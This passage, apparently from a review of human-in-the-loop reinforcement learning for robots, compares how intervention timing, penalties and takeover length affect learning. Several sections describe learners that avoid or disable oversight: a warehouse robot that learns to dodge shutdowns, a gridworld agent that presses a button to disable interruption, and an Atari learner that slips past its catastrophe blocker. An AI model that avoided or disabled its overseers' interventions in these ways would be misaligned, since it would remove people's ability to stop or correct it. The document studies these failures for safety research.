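The 0.77% figure is a major saving in labour, but the policy still received a lot of help. People and automatic helpers together controlled 56.04% of steps under *UniIntervene++*, slightly more than the 54.03% that people controlled under HIL-SERL. Programs provided nearly all the help under *UniIntervene++*, and people took over mainly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states.

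The policy needed less of this help as training went on. On a ring-moving task, its success rate without help rose from zero to 88.33%, and the scheduler raised the policy's share of control from 35.78% to 90.51%. The researchers tested the policy separately at several points, and those results are better evidence of progress than the falling share of help alone.

They also compared versions of the system on ring moving and towel folding:

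| Version | Moving a ring | Folding a towel |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0% | 0% |
| Without the movement program | 0% | 0% |
| Without steering back to the path | 50% | 47% |
| Both helpers, chosen at random | 75% | 80% |
| Both helpers, chosen by the scheduler | 88.33% | 85% |

Choosing at random with fixed probabilities still produced fairly good policies, but the learner never succeeded without the movement program. On these two tasks, the kind of help mattered more than its exact timing. Both helpers could make progress on the task, and the policy had a task reward to learn from. The earlier results with random takeovers showed that timing matters far more when the takeovers are poor and the learner has only the intervention signal to learn from.

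### Who chooses the moment

If human attention is limited, the learner can ask for help instead of waiting for a person to notice a problem. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) gives a simulated robot arm a fixed budget of requests. Its method, SPARQ, asks for help when performance drops or hasn't improved for a set number of steps, then waits before asking again. At each request, a simulated expert's action replaces the policy's. SPARQ's trigger resembles the one Teegavarapu and colleagues observed in people.

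After 50,000 steps of training to pick up a cube, SPARQ succeeded every time, using 13.2% of its budget. Asking for help at every step also gave 100% success but used 26.6%, while learning without help reached 61%. Halving the requests therefore made no difference to final success. Asking at random also reached 100%, using 12.6% of the budget. Since SPARQ and random asking made nearly the same number of requests, they differed mainly in when they asked, and this had no effect on final success.

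Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attributed this to the simplicity of the task, in which help is useful at almost any moment. Their figures support that explanation. The learner that asked at every step made only 1.33 requests per success, which implies that a typical episode lasted one or two steps and left very little opportunity to ask at the wrong time.

The timing of interventions mattered more in a harder setting. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan) trains a second network, called a gate, to decide when a person should take over. After each request, the person judges whether help was needed and whether this takeover went better than the last one. The gate uses these answers to learn the long-term value of asking for help and of not asking, and picks the option with the higher estimate. The policy gets a reward of −1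 for the step before each takeover, as in RLIF, but doesn't train on the person's steps.

Xue and colleagues tested their gate by replacing it without changing the policy's training method. On the two-legged walker, the average score was 117.55 with their gate, 6.16 with one that imitated earlier decisions to intervene, and 17.75 with one that triggered help requests when the policy was uncertain. On the hopper, the scores were much closer, at 94.14, 90.25 and 81.14. The gates may have differed in how often they triggered requests as well as when, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate timing. But the penalty applies wherever the gate triggers a request, so a bad gate trains the policy to avoid the wrong things.

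A gate can also save people the work of watching, which the intervention rate doesn't count. In a driving simulator with real people, Xue and colleagues counted every step on which someone was either watching or driving. Their method needed a person on 39.5% of steps, compared with 100% for RLIF and proxy value propagation, which needed someone to watch throughout. It also had the highest success rate, 40% compared with 19% and 17%. If watching is counted, UniIntervene++ may save much less work than 0.77% suggests, because it kept human takeover as a safety measure and someone presumably had to be ready to step in.

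### How long a takeover should last

A person who takes over from a robot also has to decide when to give control back. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) automates both the takeover and the return for a two-armed robot that learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning. The program compares the current camera images and the policy's planned movements with a memory of successful runs. After two poor matches in a row, it gives control to the operator. The policy keeps planning in the background, and after two good matches in a row, the program returns control to it.

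In both versions of the experiment, the policy trained on takeovers from five successful episodes per task in each round. After two rounds on seven tasks, automatic switching gave an average success rate of 80.0% with 122.9 seconds of operator control per task. Manual switching gave 68.6% with 179.9 seconds. Ten extra full demonstrations took about 466 seconds and gave 56.0%.

Tang and Zhi argued that people often keep control after the recovery is complete, which adds examples of things the policy can already do. In their method, a third of each training sample comes from the latest takeovers. If a takeover includes three seconds of recovery followed by two seconds of ordinary movement, only three fifths of that third, or 20% of the sample, shows recovery. If the person had let go on time, the share would have been 33%.

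This explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it directly by trimming the manual takeovers. Automatic switching also changed when takeovers began. On one task, packing a towel into a box, it used more operator time than manual switching (112.3 seconds compared with 83.3) and still did better (84% compared with 60%). Better-chosen starting points probably contributed too.

Xue and colleagues changed only the length setting in their simulations, with these average scores:

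| Length of each takeover | Hopper | Walker | Half Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 78.12 | 117.00 | 88.22 |
| 4 steps | 94.14 | 117.55 | 87.10 |
| 10 steps | 30.91 | 63.87 | 80.37 |

Ten-step takeovers gave the worst results on all three tasks. Xue and colleagues suggested that long takeovers leave the robot in states unlike those the policy normally visits, and that imperfect control may end episodes early. Poor control is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because on the hopper the score fell from 95.79 to 35.80 even with their best simulated expert. Additional ordinary movement in the training data can't be the reason, because the policy never trained on the person's steps.

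The number of takeovers may matter as well. Xue and colleagues measured training by the number of steps under expert control, up to 50,000 for the walker. If every version used all 50,000, four-step takeovers would give the policy 12,500 penalties to learn from, and ten-step takeovers only 5,000. When the total number of expert steps is fixed, longer takeovers are also fewer, so even this experiment changes frequency and duration together.

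## Whether being stopped should count against the learner

Counting penalties per takeover makes sense only if an intervention should count against the policy. RLIF and RIFT rest on that assumption. HIL-SERL stores takeovers without a penalty, and Q-OIL adds a small bonus while the person is in control. The penalties and the bonus apply to different steps, so they aren't direct opposites.

In the peg episode, RLIF gives −1 to step 29, when the policy is still pressing down on the jammed peg. Q-OIL gives its bonus to steps 30 to 39, when the person lifts and shifts the peg. No step gets both, so a learner could treat jamming the peg as bad and lifting it afterwards as good. *Res-HIL* similarly penalises the steps before a takeover and copies the correction. With a single critic, the bonus has to be small, because training passes it back to step 29, where a large bonus would outweigh the penalty.

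The conflict is over step 29 itself, which gets −1 if interventions count against the policy and 0 if they don't.

### The case for leaving interventions out

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, argued that a learner should act as if no further intervention will happen. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, a trip outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers considered the outdoor job more important.

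The lost reward alone changed the robot's behaviour in this example, without any explicit penalty. A penalty of 1 per shutdown would have lowered the value of a trip to 0. A learner can also be biased towards interventions, as when Peng and colleagues' policy learned to misbehave because takeovers earned it rewards.

A learner with more options might prevent interventions instead of changing how it does the task. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a small test of this. The shortest path to a goal crosses a cell that has a 50% chance of holding the agent until the episode ends. A detour leads to a button that disables the interruption, and the policy with the highest expected reward is to press it. This remains a concern, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the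 agent's reasoning loop. A robot arm that fits pegs can't disable its supervisor's mouse, but it can avoid the places where interventions happen, as the lander did when it avoided the ground.

### What safe interruptibility requires

Orseau and Armstrong treat an intervention as a temporary change of policy. In state s, the machine takes action a with probability

θφ(s)π_int(a|s) + (1 − θφ(s))π(a|s),

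where π is the learner's own policy and π_int is the one that replaces it during an intervention. Here φ(s) is the probability that the state calls for an intervention, and θ is the probability that the override then takes effect.

The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every φ and π_int, θ can rise to 1 over time while π still becomes optimal for the original task. Optimal here means that, in the situations that interrupted training produces, the value of following π without further interventions approaches that of the best policy. A weaker version requires only that the shortfall, averaged over time, approaches zero.

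They used a two-state problem with γ = 0.5 to show how a learner can fail this test. In state 1, the learner can stay and earn 0.9, or move to state 2 and earn 1. The best action in state 2 also earns 1, but interventions sometimes replace it with an action that earns 0. Without interventions, moving is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2, while staying in state 1 forever is worth 1.8. If interventions replace the best action at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75. A learner that takes interventions into account therefore stays in state 1, where nobody intervenes.

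Whether a learner takes them into account depends on how it estimates future value. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms for problems with finitely many actions, use these training targets:

- **Q-learning:** r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′.
- **Sarsa:** r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action that the machine actually takes next.

When an intervention replaces the next action, the replacement enters Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's. Q-learning therefore still values moving to state 2 at 2, while Sarsa values it at 1.75 or less. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if a′, the next action in its target, is instead drawn from the learner's own policy.

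The proof requires finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. The learner must also keep trying every action in every state. Interventions that always block some actions would prevent this, so some overrides have to fail. One schedule that satisfies the proof is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is at most 1. With c = 1, about 7% of overrides still fail after a million steps. A smaller c lowers the failure rate, but an emergency stop that sometimes does nothing is hard to accept on a real robot.

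Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the Q-learning result to any rule for overriding actions, including rules that inspect the policy. Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on which next action enters its training target. Langlois and Everitt showed that the usual division between off-policy and on-policy algorithms doesn't predict this. Methods that keep whichever policies earn the most reward, such as evolution strategies, do have an incentive to avoid overrides that reduce their reward.

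Like the modified version of Sarsa, soft actor-critic computes its target using a next action drawn from the current policy. HIL-SERL uses a descendant of soft actor-critic and has no intervention penalty, so in principle it should be nearly neutral about takeovers. But the proofs don't cover real-valued actions or neural networks, and HIL-SERL's critic can overvalue the steps before a rescue. RLIF and RIFT use the same family of algorithms but aren't neutral, because their reward depends on interventions.

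Orseau and Armstrong warned that discarding the interrupted data is also likely to bias the learner. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a related problem with switching off learning when someone presses the stop button. If the stop also ends the trial, longer trials earn more reward, so the learner can still discover that it gets more reward by preventing stops.

Neutrality also has drawbacks. Langlois and Everitt noted that a learner that ignores changes to its actions will also fail to avoid damaging itself, since a broken motor changes its actions too. A policy may also need to know about an intervention to resume safely. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones whose policies keep a memory of past observations. Temporary overrides left less usable information about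 the task in that memory and made later collisions more likely. The best of three designs that gave the policy information about the override cut these collisions by 74%, without making uninterrupted flight worse.

The case for neutrality also assumes that the designers have written a correct task reward. Signal-only learning has no such reward, so a learner that ignored interventions would have nothing to learn from. When there is a task reward, the choice depends on what causes the interventions. A penalty is useful when the supervisor takes over the robot arm because the policy has jammed the peg, but it teaches the wrong lesson when the operator shuts down the warehouse robot because of rain. RLIF's random false alarms do little harm because they are equally likely everywhere, whereas shutdowns for rain happen only on the robot's trips outside.

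### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made an early case for penalties in *Trial without Error*. They wanted a learner to master a task without causing a single catastrophe, though trial and error normally requires at least one. In their scheme, a person checks each action before the machine executes it and replaces any catastrophic action with a safe one. The learner receives a large penalty for proposing the catastrophic action. A neural network called the Blocker then learns to imitate the person's decisions and takes over permanently.

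They tested this on three Atari games, which have a short list of possible actions, unlike continuous control. A person supervised each game for about 4.5 hours. The results depended on how varied the catastrophes were:

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own barriers | None |
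| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

Saunders and colleagues also trained learners that received the penalties while the catastrophic actions went ahead. These learners caused far fewer catastrophes than learners without oversight, but never stopped causing them. In Pong, the reason was forgetting. As the policy learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it had fewer new examples of the penalty, and the probability it gave to a catastrophic action sometimes climbed back to 0.3. The learner whose catastrophic actions were blocked had the same problem, attempting 0.012 catastrophes per episode after it had mastered the game. This fell to 0.003 when Saunders and colleagues switched off learning.

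Both versions used penalties, so the comparison shows the value of blocking, not of the penalties. It also shows that a penalty is a poor substitute for a supervisor who can still step in. A replay buffer should reduce forgetting by keeping old examples, but the Space Invaders learner had one and still caused catastrophes when nobody blocked them. Its software limited every penalty to −1, which may have been too small.

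In Road Runner, the learner also got around its supervisor. Dying at the right moment let the player repeat Level 1 and score more points than on Level 2. An early Blocker prevented the usual way to do this, but after 16 million frames the policy learned to wait for the pursuing Coyote in the top right corner, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

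Langlois and Everitt cited this as a problem that a better choice of algorithm might avoid. Neutrality might not have been enough, though, because the game rewarded these deaths and a learner that ignored the Blocker could still have found an unblocked one by chance.

Supervision also took longer as the learner improved. Training the Pong Blocker required about 120 examples of catastrophes. At first, one frame in 166 was an example, and the person spent 0.8 seconds on each frame, so collecting them took about four hours. Once the policy had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one frame in 100,000 was an example, and collecting 120 would have taken 110 days.

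### Stops that shrink the search

Emergency stops can also keep the learner from exploring states it doesn't need. In Ainsworth and colleagues' scheme, the supervisor accepts a set of states and ends the episode whenever the policy leaves it. The task reward is between 0 and 1 per step, and the learner gets no more reward after a stop, which is the largest penalty possible when no reward is negative.

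If the expert never enters the excluded states, the best policy that remains is at least as good as the expert. If the expert sometimes enters them, the loss is at most

H Σ h(s),

where H is the episode length, h(s) is the probability that the expert visits state s during an episode, and the sum is over excluded states. For example, if these probabilities add up to 0.01 and an episode lasts 200 steps, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 200. In return, the learner has fewer states to explore, and standard bounds on the cost of learning often grow with the square of the number of states.

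On a small grid, excluding half of the states barely affected final performance and made learning much faster. In a continuous pendulum task, learners without stops began by spinning the pendulum as fast as possible. Stops based on simple limits on position and speed quickly ended this. On Half Cheetah, many learners without stops flipped the robot over and scooted along on its back, whereas those with stops learned to run.

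Ainsworth and colleagues calculated these limits from the behaviour of good policies, so the experiments don't show that people would choose equally useful ones. A fixed set of acceptable states also can't prevent stalling, because the starting state is always acceptable. They suggested changing the set over time, so that an episode would end if the policy was still at the start after a few steps.

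### When a stop counts as the end of the task

Treating a stop as the end of the task penalizes the learner, even if the reward for that step is 0. *Gymnasium* (2024), the software interface that Pronovost and colleagues used, separates two kinds of ending. Termination means the task has reached a final state, such as a crash. Truncation means the episode was cut short, usually by a time limit, and could have continued.

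The difference matters because of the critic's training target. Let e be the penalty for a stop and V(s′) the value of the next state. The target is −e + γV(s′) for a truncated episode but only −e for a terminated one. With γ = 0.99, the targets are:

| Value of next state | Penalty for the stop | Truncation | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8.9 | −1 |
| 10 | 0 | 9.9 | 0 |
| −10 | 1 | −10.9 | −1 |

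In the top row, termination lowers the target by 9.9, nearly ten times the intended penalty. This hidden penalty, γV(s′), is largest when the next state has the highest value. In the bottom row, termination makes being stopped look attractive because it ends a run of future losses. This could happen in signal-only learning, where the only rewards are 0 and −1. Leike and colleagues similarly noted that if shutdown gives a return of 0, a learner gains by preventing it when it expects positive rewards and by seeking it when it expects negative ones.

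In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argued that the target should keep γV(s′) whenever something other than the task ends the episode. They trained a simulated one-legged hopper in episodes of only 200 steps. With this rule, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

Pronovost and colleagues tested emergency stops without this rule on the lunar lander, setting the intervention penalty to zero and treating each stop as a termination. With no new reward, the policy should have stayed close to the prior, but it learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed. They therefore use truncation in RIFT.

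Their explanation is that ending the episode removes all later rewards, which outweighs the pull towards the prior. But this shouldn't happen with an exact KL penalty, because a policy that copies the prior is never penalised, so its future value is 0 and it loses nothing when a stop ends the episode. The collapse probably depended on approximations in the software, which adjusted the entropy bonus automatically and replaced the prior with a simple bell curve. If these terms add even 0.1 per step, continuing forever is worth 10. This constant wouldn't affect the policy's behaviour under truncation, since it raises all values equally. Under termination, however, the policy collects it only until the next stop, so it has a reason to avoid stops even when they carry no penalty.

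Truncation also has a weakness. If the supervisor stops every dangerous descent, the buffer may contain few steps from the states that follow, so the critic has to estimate V(s′) from data on other states. When a person takes control after the stop, storing their steps in the buffer provides some of the missing data.

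## Whether the findings hold when real people intervene

Most of the evidence on informativeness comes from programs that compare the values of actions at every step. Pronovost and colleagues haven't tested RIFT with people. They preferred simulation because it is hard to control exactly when a person intervenes. Simulation is a fair choice for testing a theory, but it leaves open whether anyone supervises a robot the way their program does.

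The amount of data is also a problem. RIFT's published settings freeze the lander's policy for the first 200,000 steps, but when Teegavarapu and colleagues compared methods under real supervisors, their runs lasted only 8,000 or 12,000 steps.

### How eight people supervised a learning robot

Teegavarapu and colleagues first studied how people intervene. They recruited eight participants who were familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each participant supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut over a rod. Participants could take over with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled about 40,000 of them.

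To judge these interventions, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task on the true reward. Its value functions, V\* and Q\*, estimate how good each state and action is. Value had usually levelled off or fallen before a takeover. Recent progress, measured as the change in value over the previous k steps, V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ), was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant. The ratio between the value of the robot's action and that of the best action was nearly the same just before takeovers as at other times, which suggests that people weren't reacting to single bad actions.

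A person who watches a peg hang above its hole for several seconds will probably intervene, but RLIF's simulated supervisor would not intervene at any timestep in that period.

The study may overstate how much people care about progress. According to its protocol, participants intervened when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making insufficient progress. If they were also instructed to do this, their interventions partly reflect the instruction. Participants could also wait before intervening because nothing could break in the simulation. A safety driver has to intervene in time to prevent a crash, even if the car is making rapid progress.

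Korkmaz and Bıyık's model predicted real interventions with some success from the current state alone, so a model may not need to track progress to be useful. Their participants intervened around 30–40% of the time and had watched three of the policy's attempts beforehand, so they had some idea of what it would do. Neither team tested the other's model.

### How good the corrections were

Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by dividing the number of steps to the goal after that action by the number after the best action, so the best action scores 1. They calculated both numbers from the reference values. If lifting a jammed peg leads to success in ten steps and continuing to push leads to success in thirty, continuing to push scores 3.

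People's actions during takeovers scored 3.16 on average, compared with 1.91 for human demonstrations. The takeover score is hard to take literally, because it would make the average corrective command slightly worse than pressing on a jammed peg. One wrong command usually adds only a step or two, because the next command can undo it. The high mean probably reflects some serious mistakes, such as dropping the object, and some steps close to the goal, where two extra steps can triple the number remaining. Errors in the learned values may also contribute.

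Whole takeovers looked better than single commands. The researchers measured how many steps closer to the goal each takeover brought the robot and divided this by the takeover's length. A ten-step takeover that starts 30 steps from the goal and ends 26 steps away scores 0.4. By this measure, 30.1% of takeovers moved the robot away from the goal, and 83.0% made less progress than the reference policy would have. The other 17% matched or beat a policy that is supposed to be optimal, which is another sign that the reference values are imperfect.

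The most useful comparison for a learner is between the person's action and the one the robot would have taken. The person's action had the higher value in 51.8–69.9% of corrections, and the low end of that range is close to chance.

Some of the apparent mistakes may have been good actions from a different strategy. The trained policies often chose different actions from the people who had supervised them, even though both succeeded about 70–80% of the time. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left while the policy grasps it from the right. A reference policy trained on only one grasp may undervalue the other. There is still reason not to copy even good corrections too closely, because a policy that averages the two grasps may miss the object.

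### A simulated supervisor that reacts to progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues used their data to build a new simulated supervisor. It intervenes at step t with probability

- α, if V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ,
- β, otherwise.

They tried windows of 1 to 32 steps and thresholds between −0.5 and 0.5, and kept the pair that best predicted human interventions: a window of k = 9 steps and a threshold of δ = −0.158, with α = 0.599 and β = 0.377.

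These settings don't quite match the description of people reacting to stalled progress. If a robot holds still for nine steps, its value changes by about 0, which is above the threshold, so the rule doesn't classify it as stalled. The value has to fall by more than 0.158, for example from 0.80 to 0.64. With γ = 0.99, that drop means going from 22 to 44 steps from the goal. The fitted rule therefore detects setbacks, such as a dropped can, better than it detects pauses.

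The two probabilities are also fairly close together. If the program randomly decides whether to intervene at every step, as the formula implies, a robot that is progressing normally has a 99% chance of a takeover within ten steps. The timing of interventions therefore carries much less information than it does with RLIF's original supervisor, which uses probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05.

The researchers then compared three rules on held-out human data. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that were real, and recall is the share of real interventions that the rule predicted.

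| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Value of the robot's action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Recent progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |

The progress rule was about twice as precise as chance, and the action-value rule about 1.4 times as precise. Both rules were still imprecise, and even the progress rule was wrong more than four times out of five when it predicted an intervention. This is partly because the test scores each step separately, so a prediction that comes slightly too early counts as an error. People are also inconsistent about when they step in, which limits how well any rule can do.

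The progress rule may have had an advantage in this test. Teegavarapu and colleagues say both the tuning and the final comparison used held-out human data. If both used the same data, the rule's scores are somewhat too high, although a rule with so few settings can't overfit much.

### What this means for the earlier simulations

RLIF's main simulations and most of RIFT's rely on the action-value rule. Since this rule predicts human timing only slightly better than chance, their scores are a poor guide to how well either method would work with people. RLIF's high walking scores with a weak expert depended on excellent timing and fell sharply when the timing was random. Real people's timing is probably somewhere between the two.

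The geometric argument is less vulnerable because it doesn't depend on a particular rule. But it assumes that an intervention depends only on the current state and action, whereas people seem to react to the last second or more. Including the recent past in the state solves this in principle, but the learner then has to tell many more situations apart.

In two of the tests by Pronovost and colleagues, the supervisor behaved more like a person. In one, it stopped the agent late, and RIFT still worked even at a delay of 64 steps. In the other, it objected to descent speeds that the expert itself used, much as an overcautious person might. RIFT learned to approach the ground more slowly than either the expert or the prior, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt, while the signal-only learner avoided the ground. These results make it more plausible that a prior would help with human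 supervisors, but the supervisors in both tests were programs that applied the same rule consistently for millions of steps.

The theory also conflicts with what operators report. In theory, the most informative supervisor objects to every small mistake. But Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in at every minor mistake made training less efficient, and they thought it made the policy too reliant on help. Both claims can be true, because the theory concerns which policies avoid interventions, whereas frequent takeovers also reduce the policy's own practice. In addition, the methods Zhao and colleagues tested don't penalise interventions, so they gain nothing from the extra information in the timing of interventions.

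### Six methods with real supervisors

Teegavarapu and colleagues next had four people supervise six methods on the cube and can tasks, in 48 runs. The methods were Q-OIL with and without imitation of corrections, imitation combined with ordinary reinforcement learning, HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and RLIF. Each run lasted 8,000 steps on the cube task and 12,000 on the can task, which would be about 13 and 20 minutes at ten commands a second.

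Q-OIL did best on both tasks and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. HG-DAgger learned something but did much worse than Q-OIL. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the budget, and HIL-SERL also took much more human effort.

The researchers repeated the comparison with three simulated supervisors, and the ranking of the methods changed with the supervisor. HIL-SERL did better with random interventions than with those that followed the action-value rule. That rule favoured HG-DAgger, so someone who tested only with it could conclude that copying corrections works better than it does with people. With the progress-based supervisor, all six methods ranked in the same order as in the human runs.

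The perfect match in rankings is good evidence that the choice of supervisor can change the result of a comparison, but weaker evidence that the progress-based supervisor would predict the right ranking elsewhere. With six methods, swapping two adjacent ones would lower the rank correlation only from 1 to 0.94. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed with people, so their order may depend on small differences. The progress-based supervisor was also derived from the same laboratory's data, collected with the same interface and on overlapping tasks.

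The quality of the corrections affected the comparison too. When the simulated supervisor's corrections came from a policy that always succeeded, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest when the corrections came from policies that succeeded only 42–58% of the time. A laboratory with very skilled operators might therefore see little benefit from Q-OIL.

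Teegavarapu and colleagues designed the best-performing method, the supervisor model and the comparison, so they had a stake in the result and knew their own method best. Four people is also a small sample. But the team gave the methods the same demonstrations and used several supervisors, which is more than most studies in this field do.

### Why RLIF won one comparison and lost the other

RLIF easily beat HG-DAgger in its own paper but failed here, where HG-DAgger made some progress. The conditions were very different. The table lists what each method received. The rows marked "with people" refer to the 48 simulated runs.

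| Method and test | Task reward | Use of corrections | Prior data | Supervisor | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF, original simulations | No | Stored | 10 or 50 expert trajectories | Mainly a program that compares action values | 500 episodes |
| RLIF, original peg test | No | Stored | 5 imperfect trajectories | A human operator | About 20 minutes |
| RLIF, with people | Unclear | Stored | 10–20 demonstrations | Four people | 8,000 or 12,000 steps |
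| HIL-SERL, with people | Yes | Stored | 10–20 demonstrations | Four people | 8,000 or 12,000 steps |
| HG-DAgger, with people | Not used | Imitated | 10–20 demonstrations | Four people | 8,000 or 12,000 steps |
| Q-OIL, with people | Yes | Stored, given a bonus and imitated | 10–20 demonstrations | Four people | 8,000 or 12,000 steps |
| RIFT, main simulations | No | None | Policy cloned from demonstrations | Program that compares action values | 2.5 million steps |

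A missing task reward could explain only part of RLIF's failure, because HIL-SERL had a task reward and failed too. It is also unclear whether RLIF lacked one here. Teegavarapu and colleagues say that all methods used the same reward definitions, but not whether RLIF kept the task reward alongside its penalties. If it did, we can learn little about signal-only learning from its failure; otherwise, RLIF had less information than Q-OIL.

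The 12,000-step limit probably mattered more. The longer task takes about 400 steps, so the limit allows only about 30 full-length episodes, compared with 500 in RLIF's simulations. Korkmaz and Bıyık also found RLIF unreliable with small amounts of data and suggested that it had too few samples to learn from. HIL-SERL trained for at least an hour per task in its original experiments, so its failure here isn't surprising either.

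But RLIF can succeed with a small budget. It did so in the peg test by Luo and colleagues, which took about 20 minutes at ten commands a second and so can't have used more than 12,000 steps. Episodes in that test lasted at most 50 steps, though, which makes it much easier to work out which action caused an intervention than in an episode of 400. In five seconds, the robot also has few ways to avoid interventions without doing the task.

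The timing of interventions was probably also less useful. RLIF penalises the last step before a takeover. If people react to a setback over nine steps, the step that caused it may be eight steps before the penalised one, and the critic needs many examples to identify it. Luo and colleagues' simulated supervisor reacts to the current action, so the penalty usually falls on the right step.

Luo and colleagues also compared RLIF with different baselines, mainly methods that imitate an expert and none that had a task reward.

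Learning without a task reward can still work with real people. Peng and colleagues trained mobile robots from scratch without one, although their method also copies the corrections and so uses much more of the information in each takeover than RLIF does. The robots' tasks were driving down a corridor and following a person, where the supervisor can also correct most mistakes immediately.

### Results on real robots

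Teegavarapu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg, with one person supervising. Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other reinforcement learning methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. They tested the shirt and peg policies on only ten episodes each, so a single episode changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

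The tests with two robot arms started from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. The researchers trained it further on 25 demonstrations per task, froze it, and then used learning to make small adjustments to its commands. They compared Q-OIL with what had been its strongest competitor, the same method without the bonus.

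| Task | Method | Full-task success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack | Without the bonus | 0% | 25.2% |
| Putting a bottle in a backpack | Q-OIL | 50% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans | Without the bonus | 30% | 23.8% |
| Pouring coffee beans | Q-OIL | 70% | 10.7% |

Both methods greatly improved the first stage of each task, picking up the bottle or passing the test tube between the arms. Their results differed in the later stage, when the robot had to stretch open a pocket or pour the beans into a beaker. A bonus that makes the policy try what the person did should be most useful there, because the robot is unlikely to discover these movements by itself.

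The backpack result, 15 successes in 30 episodes against none, is too large to be luck in testing. The coffee result, 7 in 10 against 3 in 10, could be luck, since a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 18% of the time if the two policies were equally good. The reported takeover counts for the backpack task could also reflect luck in training, because they come from one run per method and a second run with the same supervisor might have gone differently.

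### Operators who differ in skill

People also differ in ways that a single simulated supervisor can't show. Zhao and colleagues had a skilled and an unskilled operator supervise a robot that was learning to push a T-shaped block. When the operators controlled the robot themselves, the skilled one needed 99 steps per successful episode and the unskilled one needed 125. After 50 to 60 minutes, SiLRI's success rate averaged about 74% across the two operators. HG-DAgger averaged 63% at the end, with a confidence interval whose lower bound was 40%.

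This agrees with the simulations in which methods that copy corrections lost the most performance when the corrections were poor. However, each method had only one run per operator, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the operators' skill from ordinary variation between runs. Both operators could also do the task well enough, and a robot that is harder to control would probably produce a larger difference.

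### When even skilled operators struggle

*ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. Each command to the robot contains 50 numbers, compared with four for the simulated arm. When the policy is about to fail, a supervisor pauses it. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset then copies the robot's pose as closely as possible and takes control through motion capture. Even highly skilled operators often hesitate at first or pull the robot's hand back while they get used to its position.

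The researchers call this the adaptation stage and treat it differently from the recovery that follows. Each step has a reward of −1, which favours finishing quickly, and a failure has a reward of −500. In an episode with a takeover, they apply the −500 penalty at the end of the adaptation stage, so the value function treats the hesitation as part of the failure. If the penalty came when the operator took over, the hesitation would look like the start of a successful recovery, and the policy could learn to hesitate.

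The value function is also deliberately optimistic. An ordinary value function averages over everything that happened after a state, including clumsy recoveries, but this one gives more weight to outcomes above its estimate. Suppose a state led to a return of −100 half the time and −600 the other half. The average is −350, but if outcomes above the estimate count nine times as much as those below it, the estimate is −150. The policy then learns which actions led to better progress than most and favours them at test time.

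HG-DAgger did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations, both at wiping a whiteboard and at putting bread in a toaster, and its movements were often hesitant. Over three rounds of data collection, the new method's success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard task (from 9 to 16 successes in 20 trials) and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task (from 17 to 26 in 30). The new method also did better than a filter that kept only the good parts of the data, so removing the bad corrections doesn't fully explain the gain.

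The evidence for where to put the penalty is weaker. Moving it to the start of the takeover reduced success on the whiteboard task from 80% to 50%, but that version also looked 50 steps ahead instead of 16 when judging actions. Looking further ahead lowered success to 65% by itself, and the change in timing lowered it from 65% to 50%, or from 13 successes to 10 in 20 trials.
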